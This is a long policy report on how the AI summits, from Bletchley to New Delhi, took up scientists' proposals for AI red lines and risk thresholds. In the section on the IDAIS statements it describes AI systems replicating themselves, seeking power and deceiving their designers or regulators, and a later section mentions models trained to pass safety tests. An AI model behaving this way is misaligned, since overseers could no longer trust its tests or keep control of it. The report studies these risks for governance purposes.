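# How the AI Summits from Bletchley to New Delhi Treated Expert Proposals for Red Lines

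## The summits, the expert drafts and what counts as taking up a red line

The AI summits are intergovernmental meetings on artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India held the next three, and Geneva is to host the fifth in 2027. Ministers and heads of government attend alongside company executives, researchers and civil society groups. Every meeting so far has ended with at least one text for governments to endorse.

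Over the same years, scientists and campaigners drafted "red lines", limits that no AI system should cross, and asked governments to adopt them. Much of this drafting took place at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. A much wider group later signed a similar petition to governments, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*.

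| Date | Host | Name | Main texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration; Chair's Summary |
| May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom as co-chair (Seoul) | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration and annexed Statement of Intent; Seoul Ministerial Statement; Frontier AI Safety Commitments (by companies) |
| February 2025 | France (Paris) | AI Action Summit | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
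| February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | AI Impact Summit | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact |

### Four terms and one hazard

The scientists, the ministers and the companies all used similar words to mean different things when they wrote about the same dangers. The example of an AI system helping somebody make a biological weapon is enough to show the differences.

A red line is a limit stated in advance that an AI system, or its developer or user, must not cross whatever the benefit. A red line on biological weapons would forbid any AI system from giving anyone substantial help in designing one, however much the same system might speed up medical research. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, a group of experts that included the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell divided red lines into those on unacceptable uses, which bind people, and those on unacceptable behaviours, which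 bind the system even when a person has asked for the behaviour. They wanted a good red line to be clear enough to measure, obviously about severe harm, and the same everywhere. They acknowledged that the weapons line does badly on clarity, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and existing knowledge. The same paragraph on culturing bacteria could help a student with homework or give someone making a weapon the step they lacked.

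A threshold is a defined level of capability or risk that requires a set response. In an invented example for the same hazard, the developer must restrict access before release if untrained people complete more of the steps towards a dangerous pathogen with the model than with a search engine alone, by a stated margin. The response can be quite mild, but a threshold that requires an outright halt works as a red line. A red line that uses a word like "substantial" also needs a threshold before anyone can test whether a system has crossed it.

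The ministers who met in Seoul used the term "severe risk". They recognised that severe risks could come from a model able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, according to the text reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The risk would be severe "without appropriate mitigations", meaning safeguards that lower it, such as access limits, monitoring or training a model to refuse. The ministers did not prohibit anything, so a model with the dangerous capability may stay on the market if its safeguards are good enough.

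The term "intolerable risk" comes from the companies' commitments. In the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen developers agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The commitments cover only frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. For biological weapons, this means that a company will not develop or release a model that could help make one if it cannot bring the risk below its threshold. This is closer to a red line than anything the ministers wrote, because it can stop a model from being developed or released. But each company sets its own threshold, with input from its home government "as appropriate".

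Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, described this division of labour in the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. She said companies would set the thresholds of risk beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would work together on the thresholds at which risks become severe. This report calls that arrangement "delegation to companies". It is easy to miss in the coverage. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* was about thresholds of severe risk, but its headline could have led readers to think that 27 governments were about to ban something.

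### How a summit produces a text

The host sets a summit's agenda. Britain convened the Bletchley meeting to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). India built its summit around seven "chakras", or pillars, listed in the declaration's preamble (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026), and one of them concerned the trustworthiness of AI systems. The host also prepares a draft declaration, which officials from the invited governments negotiate, mostly in private.

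One such draft is the revised New Delhi text that the secretariat of the Council of the EU, where the governments of the member states meet, sent to its delegations on 10 February 2026. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) leaves the number of countries blank and lists the endorsers as "A", "B" and "C", but is otherwise complete. The declaration that governments adopted eleven days later, as printed in NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration signed by US, Russia, China* (2026), differs from it by one word and some punctuation. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that the final text came out late on the Saturday, when most people had expected it on the Friday, so whatever caused the delay barely changed the wording. Countries also settled the Bletchley declaration early, agreeing to it on the first of that summit's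 two days.

If the pattern from these two summits holds across the series, a scientist who argues for a red line from the summit stage is probably addressing people who have already settled the text. The time to make the case to the host's drafters and the officials who comment on the draft is weeks or months earlier.

Governments then decide whether to endorse the text. Endorsement is a political act, with no ratification by parliaments, no inspections and no penalty for a breach. Governments can join late. New Zealand added its name to the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) almost a year after the meeting. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined the New Delhi text within days, which raised the total from 88 countries and international organisations to 91, according to The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens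 As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Governments can also attend a summit without endorsing its text. China took part in the Seoul summit in person but is not among the 27 countries whose ministers signed the statement there. A host usually wants many governments to endorse the text, so the most reluctant one it hopes to include has considerable influence over its strongest wording.

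A summit's host can avoid needing the other participants' agreement by issuing a statement in its own name. The UK did this at Bletchley with the Chair's Summary, which therefore did not commit anyone else.

None of these texts is legally binding, so much depends on the verbs. A government that "commits" makes a promise about its own conduct, which critics can later check. To "recognise" or "acknowledge" something is to agree that it is true or important, without saying what the government will do about it. "Take note of" is weaker still. The UN General Assembly has stated that the phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval in its resolutions, and diplomats carry that usage into other meetings. In Seoul, the leaders "welcome" their own plan for cooperation on safety science but only "note" the company commitments.

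The Seoul ministers used "committed" four times, but never in the part on safety. They were committed to conditions that favour innovation, AI resources for researchers, AI education and advances in the technology. On thresholds for severe risk, they wrote that they "plan to collaborate". The British press release of the same day used stronger wording, in which 27 nations "commit to work together on severe AI risks". What governments commit to also matters. In New Delhi they declared that they "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations", a promise so vague that it would be hard to break.

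### What the scientists asked for

Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang started the dialogues. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Zhang, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. They and their colleagues held the first dialogue at Ditchley Park near Oxford in October 2023. CHAI, Russell's research centre, published their statement in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit opened.

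The nineteen signatories recommended "clear red lines" but did not specify them. Under their proposal, operators would have to immediately shut down any system that crossed a line, along with every copy of it. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to convince regulators, during training and again before release, that their systems would not cross the lines. The group also wanted compulsory registration of models above a certain capability, independent audits, and a third of AI research spending to go to safety. A former head of the British government's Office for AI was among the signatories, but neither CHAI nor the organisers report a session with serving ministers.

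The list came in Beijing, on 10 and 11 March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five lines, which its drafters called non-exhaustive. In substance:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as copying.
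- Power seeking: no system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- Assisting weapon development: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm.
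- Deception: no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or how able it is to cross the other lines.

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid an ability, the line on power seeking forbids an act, and the line on weapons forbids an effect on other people. On a literal reading, a system that could run a damaging cyberattack alone has crossed the line even if it sits behind strict access controls and never runs one, so the safeguards that the Seoul ministers had in mind would not obviously help. The line on power seeking is much looser because it depends on how "unduly" is interpreted. The deception line matters to the other four because regulators would rely on tests to enforce them, and those tests are worthless if a system can fool its testers.

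The signatories knew the lines were not ready for use and called for methods to make them testable before any system came close to crossing them. Their enforcement plan was more concrete than the lines. States would register models and training runs above set thresholds and align their national rules, and developers would carry the burden of proof. A country would gain access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met the common standard.

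The signatories in Beijing also included Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner; Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister; Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI; and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. Zhipu joined the company commitments in Seoul two months later. On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented the lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' notice, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The notice is decent evidence that the scientists had access to senior officials, but it is weak evidence that the officials agreed with them, because it names none of them and organisers seldom report that a meeting went badly.

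By the time the group met in Venice in September 2024, two summits had taken place. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the signatories praised the summits for the foundational principles that states and developers had accepted and for the resulting AI safety institutes, state-backed bodies that test advanced models. They wanted the summits to continue, and wrote that states "must go further than they do today". Under their proposal, a developer would have to show its own country's authorities that none of its systems, released or still in development, would cross a red line of the kind drafted in Beijing.

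The requirements would depend on an "early-warning threshold", a level of capability which suggests that a model may be nearing a red line. Below it, limited testing would be enough. Above it, the developer would have to submit a safety case, here meaning a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors would check the developer's claims, and states could require outside experts to approve the case before any further training or release. Monitoring would continue afterwards. An international body would bring the national authorities together and could in time set standards for verification. The signatories presented all this as building on companies' existing voluntary policies, so it is less of a rival to the Seoul commitments than it first appears. The main change is that developers would have to convince people outside the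 company that a model is safe.

Policymakers joined the later part of the Venice meeting, as did Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Robinson signed the statement, as did Ong Chen Hui of Singapore's media and technology regulator. The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), quotes Zhang as saying that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements as a reference for their policies and regulations. He may well be right, but he was one of the conveners and did not say which policies.

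The fourth meeting, in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, fell between the Paris and New Delhi summits. The earlier statements had treated loss of control mostly as a future danger, but this time the scientists wrote that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They asked for safety assurance from developers and research into systems that are safe by design. They also asked for what IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* calls "Global Verifiable Red Lines", meaning actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. The word "verifiable" was new and addressed the complaint about clarity. Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Russell and Fu Ying signed again, along with staff of the AI companies Anthropic and StepFun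 and of a state-affiliated Chinese technology institute.

The group then took the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation whose head also signed the statement. Its newsletter *Special Edition* (2025) names some of the officials Hinton met that week: Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and a Politburo member, and Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. Concordia AI adds that the official summaries of those meetings do not reveal which safety risks came up.

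After New Delhi the scientists changed their approach. They met at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, and the statement they signed, printed in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), does not contain the phrase "red line". It covers a narrower subject, cyberattacks and biological misuse by people outside government, and its central request is that states acknowledge the shared threat and commit to preventing it. One of its several priorities on cyberattacks is that governments and developers should jointly set levels of cyber capability that trigger testing before release and, where warranted, delay. These thresholds should be fixed "through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". On biology, the signatories wanted public authorities to have early access to models so that developers do not make the most serious judgements alone. Delaying a release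 is much weaker than banning it, but the insistence on law, after two and a half years of voluntary texts, is if anything firmer than before.

### A scale of receptiveness

A government can take up a proposal to very different degrees, so there is no single answer to whether the summits took up the experts' proposals. The five steps below describe these degrees, again using the biological weapon as the example.

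1. Experts heard. Officials receive the proposal, at a summit or beside it. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told the Seoul summit that there was an urgent need for consensus on international red lines, and that counts.
2. Hazard named. Governments endorse a text that identifies the danger the experts identified, such as an AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon. General concern about risk does not count.
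3. Threshold promised. Governments say that they will work out how much help with such a weapon is too much, ideally by a date.
4. Threshold defined. Governments publish the level and the response that is due when a model reaches it, precisely enough that two competent testers would agree on whether it has.
5. Threshold enforced. An authority independent of the developer checks models against the level and can hold back or withdraw one that exceeds it.

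The scale measures what governments do. If a company sets a precise threshold for itself, no government moves to "threshold defined", but a government that wrote the company's figure into law would. Because the response to crossing a threshold can be anything from an extra round of tests to a permanent halt, a summit that defined one might still fall short of what the scientists asked for in Beijing, which was that no system that crosses the line should exist.

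## Four views of how receptive the summits have been

People who followed the summits closely disagree about how far governments have moved up this scale, and some think it measures the wrong thing. Before Paris, researchers at two think tanks expected governments to move up it summit by summit. Stuart Russell and others who fear catastrophic risk say that governments promised thresholds in Seoul and then abandoned them. The French and Indian hosts and some academics reply that the summits were right to move on to matters that affect more people. Many civil society groups were sceptical from the start because the summits relied on promises from the companies those groups wanted governments to regulate.

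### Limits can come one summit at a time

In January 2025, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues argued for patience in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, published on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. They began with what two short meetings had produced, which might have taken years longer through ordinary institution-building. Governments including the United States and China had jointly acknowledged, for the first time, that the most advanced AI brings particular safety risks. Several countries had founded AI safety institutes, which then formed a ten-member network. A group of scientists had published an interim report on the evidence, and companies had signed the Seoul commitments.

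They also thought that if the two countries with the most advanced AI ever agreed on a limit, it would most likely be at the summits, because no other forum was suitable. Apart from the UN, the summits were the only international forum on AI in which China considered itself a founding member. China did not accept the Western-led G7 and OECD as legitimate places to govern AI for the whole world, and the UN is badly suited to detailed technical agreements between major powers.

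On this model, each summit sets work that the next one checks. The companies that signed in Seoul had promised to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris. In November 2024, companies reported their progress at a conference held by GovAI and the British AI Safety Institute. Dennis and colleagues wanted them to report again in Paris, and wanted more Chinese companies to sign, since only Zhipu AI had. Nobody could force a company to keep its promise, but a company that expected questions at every summit would find it harder to drop one quietly.

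They wrote that, for the time being, "simply locking in previous commitments may be more important than further strengthening them". Donald Trump was about to return to the White House, his intentions on AI safety were unclear, and China had not joined the Seoul Declaration. Governments that demanded too much in Paris might drive away the participants they most needed. Governments could leave more ambitious commitments for a summit where these were politically possible.

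*AI risk thresholds*, a plan for the Paris summit by Bengüsu Özcan of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels, is more ambitious. Governments would first agree that they needed common international thresholds and common definitions of terms such as "deception" and "control". They would then adopt interim thresholds in words, based on the computing power used to train a model and on whether it could help with biological synthesis, replicate itself, or alter and improve its own code. Those capabilities are close to the Beijing lines on weapons and replication, but in Özcan's plan they would mark a model as especially risky without automatically forbidding it. Experts would put numbers on the thresholds where they could, and later summits would revise them. Each participating country would also set up a regulator by the end of 2025 to apply the common standards.

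Nobody yet knew where the thresholds should lie. Özcan responded that experts in radiology and food safety have set interim limits by consensus when data were scarce, and that an imperfect threshold protects the public better than none. She also pointed to nuclear power, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) outlines what a national regulator should do and leaves each country to decide how.

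The nuclear comparison is less encouraging than it looks because the IAEA has a statute and a permanent staff, and the summits have neither. Work on a half-finished threshold therefore continues only if the next host wants it to. Dennis and colleagues saw this weakness and wanted a regular timetable, a more open way of choosing hosts, and possibly joint hosting by a leading AI country and another country. They also warned that France's wider agenda could dilute the work on safety, although it might bring in countries such as India.

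Özcan's think tank had asked for more before Seoul. ICFG's *AI Summit South Korea briefing*, which the think tank published under an earlier name, called for two summits a year devoted to catastrophic risk and a ban on the open release of models trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. The plan for Paris contains no such ban. Asking for what the next meeting might grant is sensible if there will be many more meetings, but much less attractive to anyone who thinks, as the scientists in Beijing did, that the limits must be ready before any system comes close to them.

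### Governments promised thresholds and then dropped them

Those who now accuse governments of backing out were fairly pleased with the first two summits and became angry only after the Paris summit. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group led by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, listed the company commitments among the first two summits' achievements and called them a "non-binding minimum standard".

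Shortly before that summit, the AI policy publication Transformer obtained the draft statement. Transformer's *Leaked* noted that governments had said in Seoul that they hoped to have proposals on thresholds ready for consideration before Paris, but that the draft neither mentioned thresholds nor explained how governments would develop them later. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called the draft "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reported that the final text was the same as the draft. It also quoted Russell, who called the statement's omission of catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude".

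Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, of the French non-profit SaferAI, focused more on the event itself. In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, they wrote that the organisers had sidelined the 100 scientists behind the international safety report and left no room in the programme for companies to report on the frameworks they had promised in Seoul. The second charge is serious because Dennis and colleagues had been counting on that reporting to keep companies honest. If the next host can leave it off the agenda, companies have little reason to fear being asked about their frameworks.

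The critics thought the delay dangerous because they expected very powerful systems soon. Transformer cited Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expected human-level AI by 2027, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who thought it could arrive within five years. It also described a collective action problem, in which each government wants the world to be safe but also wants its own companies to win. A country that restrains its developers when others don't may only hand the lead to foreign companies. On this reasoning, only an international agreement can help, and promoting French start-ups used up a year that governments could have spent working towards one.

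Tegmark blamed the British and American refusals to sign on the weakness of the text. In a statement quoted by Euronews (2025), he called its "appeasing words that lack substance" a step backwards. That explanation fits the British government, which complained about a lack of practical clarity on global governance, but it fits the Americans badly. As the Taipei Times (2025) observed, Britain's reason seemed to be the opposite of theirs, and JD Vance, the US vice-president, had warned in his Paris speech against too much regulation. A stronger text might have persuaded Britain to sign but still not the United States.

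The change in Paris was real but less sudden than some accounts suggest. Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* described safety as the sole focus of the first two summits, whereas Dennis and colleagues recalled that the hosts in Seoul had already made innovation and inclusivity priorities alongside safety.

Few in this group want to give up on international talks. Campos and Touzet saw progress at the side events in Paris and suggested splitting future summits into two tracks, one for governing frontier AI and one for its public benefits. If that failed, they thought governments might need a new forum. Their model was the 1955 Geneva conference, where scientists from Cold War rivals discussed civilian nuclear technology and helped bring about a lasting forum on nuclear governance.

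Russell has been both harsh and conciliatory. Fortune (2026) reported that in New Delhi he told the news agency AFP that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", which he called "a total dereliction of duty". When the declaration came out a few days later, Dawn reported that he described its commitments as "not completely inconsequential" and said the most important thing was that there were any at all. The two remarks are compatible, since someone who thinks governments are failing badly can still want them to keep meeting.

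### The summits were right to move on from catastrophic risk

An essay published by eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade and development, agrees with Transformer about what happened in Paris but welcomes it. The essay points out that governments merely "noted" the voluntary safety commitments, which "falls just short of ignoring" them. It calls the change "a triumph of clarity and purpose" because governments had turned from speculative long-term risks to jobs, market concentration and the public good.

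Writing in *Expert Comment*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green of Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI were also glad to see less of what they called "'AI safety' rhetoric". They preferred the Paris statement's attention to human rights, sustainability, inclusion and the future of work. They were wary of who gains from safety rules, because large AI companies often ask for them and rules that are expensive to follow can keep smaller rivals out of the market. Vance had made the same point in Paris, although the Oxford group doubted that his government would do much about market power.

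They did not want less regulation, and they called Paris a missed opportunity because the leading democracies had failed to agree on a common approach to regulating AI. So the fact that they welcomed the new agenda is poor evidence that the summit succeeded on that agenda.

In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, regards human extinction as a far-fetched risk that distracts from urgent ones. But his urgent risks include AI that helps people without expertise make chemical or biological weapons, and AI that carries out cyberattacks. He wants public bodies to keep testing advanced models for both.

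Someone who dismisses every scenario in which machines take over can still want a threshold for the weapons risks that the Seoul ministers named. The case against existential risk therefore justifies dropping only part of the work that lapsed in Paris. Dropping the rest requires a separate argument, either that governments were already handling weapons risks elsewhere or that a summit was the wrong place to handle them.

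The French hosts, Emmanuel Macron and his AI envoy Anne Bouverot, opened the Paris summit by stressing inclusivity and consensus, according to New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025). Before the summit, Bouverot had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said that there was "no evidence" for them, Transformer reported. The Indian organisers were less dismissive. Debjani Ghosh, of the Indian government's policy institute NITI Aayog, told ThePrint that India was deliberately moving the discussion towards impact, return on investment and tangible benefits for citizens. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, said that countries must also find "collective solutions for mitigating risks", according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*.

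*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), from the think tank Carnegie India, gives the fullest defence of New Delhi. It argues that getting AI to people who lack it is a legitimate purpose for global cooperation in its own right, and should not have to wait until governments have dealt with safety. Most countries do not build frontier models. Their governments worry about who controls the computing power, whether AI works in their languages, and whether rules written by the leading developers' home countries will entrench today's inequalities. Brookings reported a similar fear that economic and regulatory barriers could shut much of the world out of AI. A government with that fear could reasonably see a proposal for red lines as a proposal to restrict its access.

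Singh and colleagues counted fifteen references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, fourteen in Seoul's and six in the Paris statement, and reported that the New Delhi declaration did not contain the word "safety". The count is a crude measure, since a text can address a danger under another name and the New Delhi drafters preferred "secure" and "trusted". But Singh and colleagues are sympathetic to India, so the decline is hard to attribute to hostile reporting.

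Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras who chaired the New Delhi working group on safe and trusted AI, rejects the idea that India abandoned safety. In *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), a podcast interview with Nidhi Singh, he said that more than 60 per cent of the summit's events concerned safety and related matters, but the related matters included access to AI and cross-border collaboration. His group also produced a plan for a shared library of safety tests and a guidance note on AI governance, which 22 countries endorsed.

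Ravindran mainly argued that it would be counterproductive to open the discussion with a 0.0001 per cent risk of extinction in countries that could use AI to improve basic healthcare, schooling and public services. He gave no source for that number and probably meant it only as an illustration, but it shows why he and Russell don't engage with each other's arguments. At odds of one in a million, almost any improvement in rural healthcare deserves more of a minister's time, but Russell thinks the odds are far higher.

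He also said that almost none of the countries that supported the guidance note would have done so if it had been prescriptive. He did not think prescriptive global rules were a good idea anyway, because every country has its own concerns. This is the clearest rejection of red lines from anyone close to the hosts. But in the same interview, four months after the summit, he acknowledged that AI systems had begun to find and exploit software flaws on their own, which people had not expected. He thought the world would adapt if governments acted quickly.

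### Voluntary promises leave the companies in charge

Civil society groups criticised the first summit before it opened. In an open letter, more than 100 organisations called the Bletchley meeting "a missed opportunity" and objected to a closed event dominated by big technology firms, Computer Weekly reported in *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'*. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, coordinated the letter with two digital rights groups, and the signatories included Amnesty International and the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation.

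The few campaigners who did get in said much the same. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), they urged governments to put regulation of well-established harms ahead of a narrow focus on frontier models. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023), Kak, who runs AI Now, told leaders and executives that they risked "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors". These groups, then, saw no early openness at Bletchley or Seoul for governments to abandon later.

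The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made the most detailed version of the objection just before the Seoul summit. Companies had promised at Bletchley to let the British AI Safety Institute test their latest models before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) cited press reports that three of the four major developers had not done so for their newest models. It argued that even full cooperation would achieve little, because the AI Safety Institute had no legal power to delay a model, attach conditions to its release or keep it off the market. A medicines regulator in the same position would test drugs against the manufacturer's own standards and have no power to stop the sale of those that failed.

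They also doubted the tests. A developer can train a model on the questions that testers will ask, or change the model after the test, and laboratory results are little guide to how a product will behave once millions of people use it. This is a problem for anyone who wants thresholds, including the scientists, because a threshold is only as reliable as the test behind it. The institute proposed a law that would let public bodies demand access to models and training data, and block releases that appeared too unsafe.

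Voluntary access to models did improve. MacCarthy noted that by late 2024 the British and American institutes had tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. But neither institute could have stopped those releases, so the improvement does not address the main complaint.

Fran Bennett, then interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, applied the same reasoning to the Seoul commitments. According to *AI Seoul Summit* (Jackson, 2024), she found it "problematic" that companies were deciding for themselves what was dangerous and what to do about it. She thought it was good that they were establishing norms, but she also wanted regulation, and institutions that would "draw the line from the perspective of the people affected".

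The tone was harsher by the time of New Delhi. In *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a paper for AI Now, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) warned that voluntary arrangements can create "the illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before. They noted that chief executives who ignore other international forums attend the summits, and that organisers have consistently reserved the second day for private talks between governments and industry. They also asked whether campaigners should attend at all, given that fights over AI are most effective at national and local level. Their answer was a hesitant yes, because the summits at least give critics a chance to change the subject, as happened at Bletchley, which was meant to be about future dangers but provoked a public argument about present ones.

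Erika Guevara Rosas of Amnesty International said in its *Global/India* (2026) that the summits had proven "largely irrelevant and ineffective" at advancing binding protections, and that India's use of facial recognition and automated welfare systems was already harming marginalised people. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, wrote that the New Delhi summit "promises little more than spectacle", according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism*.

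Ravindran disputes part of this. His working group contained only countries and international organisations, with no companies, and he objected to treating the companies as villains when they had been happy to support its shared library of tests. But he also said that the organisers had kept the guarantees required by the companies' New Delhi commitments "lightweight", which supports AI Now's argument.

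### Where the views overlap

Russell, Tegmark and Transformer want binding limits, and so do Amnesty and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Guevara Rosas asked for "clear prohibitions", which amounts to a demand for red lines. But she wants to prohibit technologies that are incompatible with human rights, and her examples concern what the state does to people with fairly ordinary software. The Beijing scientists wanted to prohibit systems that replicate themselves or help to build weapons, so a treaty could fully satisfy either side without including anything the other asked for.

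The two groups come closest to agreeing on enforcement. A public authority that could inspect models and keep them off the market would help against both voice-cloning tools that enable fraud and models that help to design pathogens. Gaia Marcus, the Ada Lovelace Institute's director, combined the two groups' complaints after Paris. In Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*, she criticised the statement for failing to build on the safety commitments of earlier summits and for offering no tools to hold companies accountable, though she welcomed the new coalition on sustainable AI and the foundation for public-interest AI. After New Delhi, Sacha Alanoca and Chinasa Okolo made a similar combination of complaints in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (2026), objecting to the move away from governance and safety and to the way organisers had pushed civil society to the margins.

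Dennis and colleagues, like Singh and Ravindran, want broad participation. They want many governments to attend, above all those of the United States and China, and are willing to accept weaker wording to keep them there. They argue that a limit would achieve little without the countries where the developers are, so it makes sense to secure attendance first and add substance later. Singh and Ravindran treat broad participation as closer to an end in itself, because they believe developing countries have a right to help decide what is discussed.

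The difference matters if wider participation doesn't bring more substantive agreements, and Ravindran's experience suggests that it may not. If nearly every supporter would have abandoned a prescriptive guidance note, then each new country that joins on easy terms may be one more that would object to stricter ones. That would make it harder to reach limits by small steps, though one working group at one summit is thin evidence.

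Finally, although they sound very different, the Oxford academics and AI Now both dislike the summits' early concentration on future catastrophes, and both suspect that it suited the largest companies. They disagree about whether the new agenda is an improvement. AI Now feared that talk of access and inclusion would become a sales pitch for the same companies' products.

### Five questions of fact

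Whether a distant catastrophe deserves more attention than present discrimination depends on values as well as probabilities, so evidence alone cannot settle it. But the four views also include claims about what governments and companies did, which readers can check against the record.

1. What did governments adopt in Seoul? Transformer's charge of a broken promise needs a promise to have existed. If the ministers only expressed a hope, the French hosts had less to abandon, and the summits had made less progress by then than Dennis and colleagues believed.
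2. Are the limits that companies set for themselves good enough? The gradual approach depends on companies publishing meaningful thresholds and keeping to them when it is expensive. The Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now predict that they will not, at least without a law behind them.
3. Why did the work on thresholds stop in Paris? Campos and Touzet point to decisions by the French organisers, which another host could have made differently. If the new American government would have blocked the work anyway, the choice of host mattered much less.
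4. What is the wide endorsement of the New Delhi declaration worth? Singh and colleagues see proof that a developing country can set terms that the major powers will accept. Kak told reporters that the American signature showed the agenda to be "AI-industry approved". Brookings raised a possibility between the two, that the United States rejects binding rules but may be open to voluntary cooperation.
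5. Is the summit format itself the obstacle? DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) points out that the earlier summits "were not structured to produce binding multilateral standards either". If that is the reason for the missing limits, a more committed host in Geneva would run into the same difficulty, and Campos and Touzet's idea of a separate forum becomes more attractive. If politics is the reason, a new forum would probably fail too.

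## Bletchley and Seoul: how far ministers took up the scientists' limits

At Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they set no limits on those models. In the declaration, which the UK Government published, they attributed the danger to deliberate misuse and to models that fail to follow human intentions. They were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they worried that AI would amplify disinformation. Senior policymakers had only recently taken up AI safety and had previously talked mainly about "AI ethics", according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS.

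Governments promised cooperation and research. They resolved to work together to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks, which left each of them to decide when action was appropriate. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier AI and to develop their own policies, which might differ with "national circumstances". They said that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. They also said countries should consider a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. The declaration does not specify any ability that a model must not have or any point at which a developer must stop.

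On the scale of receptiveness, the declaration's mention of biotechnology falls just short of "hazard named". The declaration does not say that an AI model might help somebody make a pathogen, and a government can worry about biotechnology in general without accepting that risk.

The scientists who met at Ditchley Park in October had hoped to influence this kind of text. FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), an announcement by the research group that organised the meeting, lists informing "intergovernmental processes" among its purposes. But the scientists' call for red lines came out only a day or two before governments agreed the declaration, too late to change it.

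### Limits and a pause came up in discussion

Participants at Bletchley discussed limits on AI. They held eight roundtables on the first day, and the UK Government published the chairs' summaries in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired the roundtable on losing control of AI. According to her summary, governments might need "greater restrictions upon, or potentially even a pause in" some frontier AI development, so that people could enjoy the benefits of existing systems while researchers worked on safety.

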